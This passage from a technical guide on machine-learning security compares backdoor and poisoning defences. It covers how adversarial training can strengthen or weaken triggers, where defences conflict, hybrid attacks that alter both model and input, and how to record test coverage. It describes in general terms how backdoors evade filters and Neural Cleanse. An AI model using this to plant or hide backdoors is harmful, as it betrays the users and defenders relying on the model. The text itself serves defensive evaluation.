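Adversarial training improved robustness to adversarial examples in all three cases, but it also made the backdoor much more effective. According to Weng and colleagues, adversarial training discourages the network from using faint patterns that a small change can destroy. A solid patch that always appears with one class survives those changes, so the network relies on it more.

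They also reported that two methods for filtering poisoned data worked worse with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning, the share of removed examples that were poisoned fell from 81.6% to 50.1% for one filter and from 100% to 48.2% for the other. The drop can't all be attributed to adversarial training, because the type of poisoning also changed. The ordinary networks were tested with wrongly labelled poisoned examples, while the adversarially trained ones were tested with correctly labelled examples, which are harder to spot.

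Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it, reduced the success of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 to 39.3% after ordinary training and 1.2% after adversarial training. This comparison has the same problem, because the labels differed, but it is still a reason not to assume that adversarial training weakens every backdoor defence.

The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review questioned whether "trade-off" was the right term. It suggested the narrower finding that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up correctly labelled triggers more readily. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also provides evidence against a general trade-off. It reports a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training but succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

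*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the disagreement. It reports the same harmful effect when training allowed small changes to every pixel, but not when it allowed larger ones. When each pixel could change by up to 12/255 of the brightness range, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 100% of the time. At 16/255, its success rate fell close to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

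Training on images whose pixels had been moved worked much better, cutting the patch backdoor's success to about 3% while keeping accuracy near 84%, probably because moving the pixels distorts the patch. The same training did little against a backdoor that blended a faint pattern across the whole image, but training with small brightness changes stopped it. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of change. Across seven backdoors, average success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, a loss that few security teams could accept in a malware detector.

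*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training made three networks much harder to fool with altered inputs but didn't reduce the success of a newer backdoor. Adversarial training can therefore strengthen a backdoor, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on the trigger and on which changes the defender includes in A(x).

All these trade-off experiments used images, so they don't show which result to expect from a decision-tree detector that reads file headers. A defender who adds adversarial training to a malware detector should repeat the backdoor tests on the new model, using several kinds of trigger.

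### Controls that pass separate tests but fail together

Controls that act at different stages, such as filtering before training and input checks afterwards, may still conflict. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) used image classifiers to test the rule that such controls can be combined safely. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible and incompatible combinations, was 40% on eight combinations from earlier work and 36% on 30 new ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

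The researchers proposed asking instead whether a later defence removes something that an earlier one needs, or overwrites its changes. For example, some owners plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark so that they can recognise stolen copies, and later adversarial training may erase it. This approach scored 90% on the earlier work, which the researchers had used to design their method, and 86% on a second test. The second figure is therefore the better guide to how well the method works.

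Duddu and colleagues classify defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible, since both try to suppress unusual examples. Experiments by Weng and colleagues provide a counterexample when the trigger is common enough and the examples containing it are correctly labelled. A compatibility chart can suggest which combinations to try first, but it can't replace testing the actual pair.

Hybrid attacks create a similar problem even when the defences don't interfere with each other. If an insider edits the weight in the earlier two-part toy attack, the malware passes only when both the file and the model have changed. The original model would flag the altered file in a robustness test, and the edited model would flag the original malware in a separate test, so both results would look reassuring.

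In *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues built a hybrid attack on image classifiers that neither backdoor defences nor adversarial-example defences stopped. Their corrupted model handled ordinary adversarial inputs correctly, so a customer who tested only for evasion could have mistaken it for a well-defended one. A defender therefore needs at least one test in which the attacker alters both the model and the input.

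### What to record about coverage

For each control, a defender should record what it inspects and when, which attacks it faced, how strong they were, and whether the attacker knew about the control. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a 20-year survey also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommend testing with strong attacks adapted to the defence, stating a limit on the attacker's queries and computing power, and reporting accuracy with and without an attack. For a security detector, the defender should also record the false positive rate, because a small loss of accuracy can mean thousands of extra alerts a day.

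The private-training experiment by Waheed and colleagues would produce this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Differentially private training, stricter setting |
| What it limits | The influence of each training example |
| Attack tested | Training-data backdoor with a nonsense word as trigger |
| Attack size | 67, 673 and 3,367 of 67,349 examples |
| Backdoor success | 2.0%, 50.2% and 98.6% |
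| Accuracy on clean inputs | 90.1%, 89.5% and 88.1% |
| Attacker adapted to this control | No |
| Input attacks, edited models and hybrids | Not tested with this control |

The defender can then make a table of controls, with rows for input attacks, training-data attacks, model-level attacks, hybrids and threats outside these categories, such as a faulty feature extractor. Each cell should contain a measured result or "not tested", because a tick would hide the difference between 67 poisoned examples and 3,367. After retraining the model or changing a control, the defender should mark the affected results as out of date until someone repeats the tests, including those for attacks that the new control was not meant to stop.
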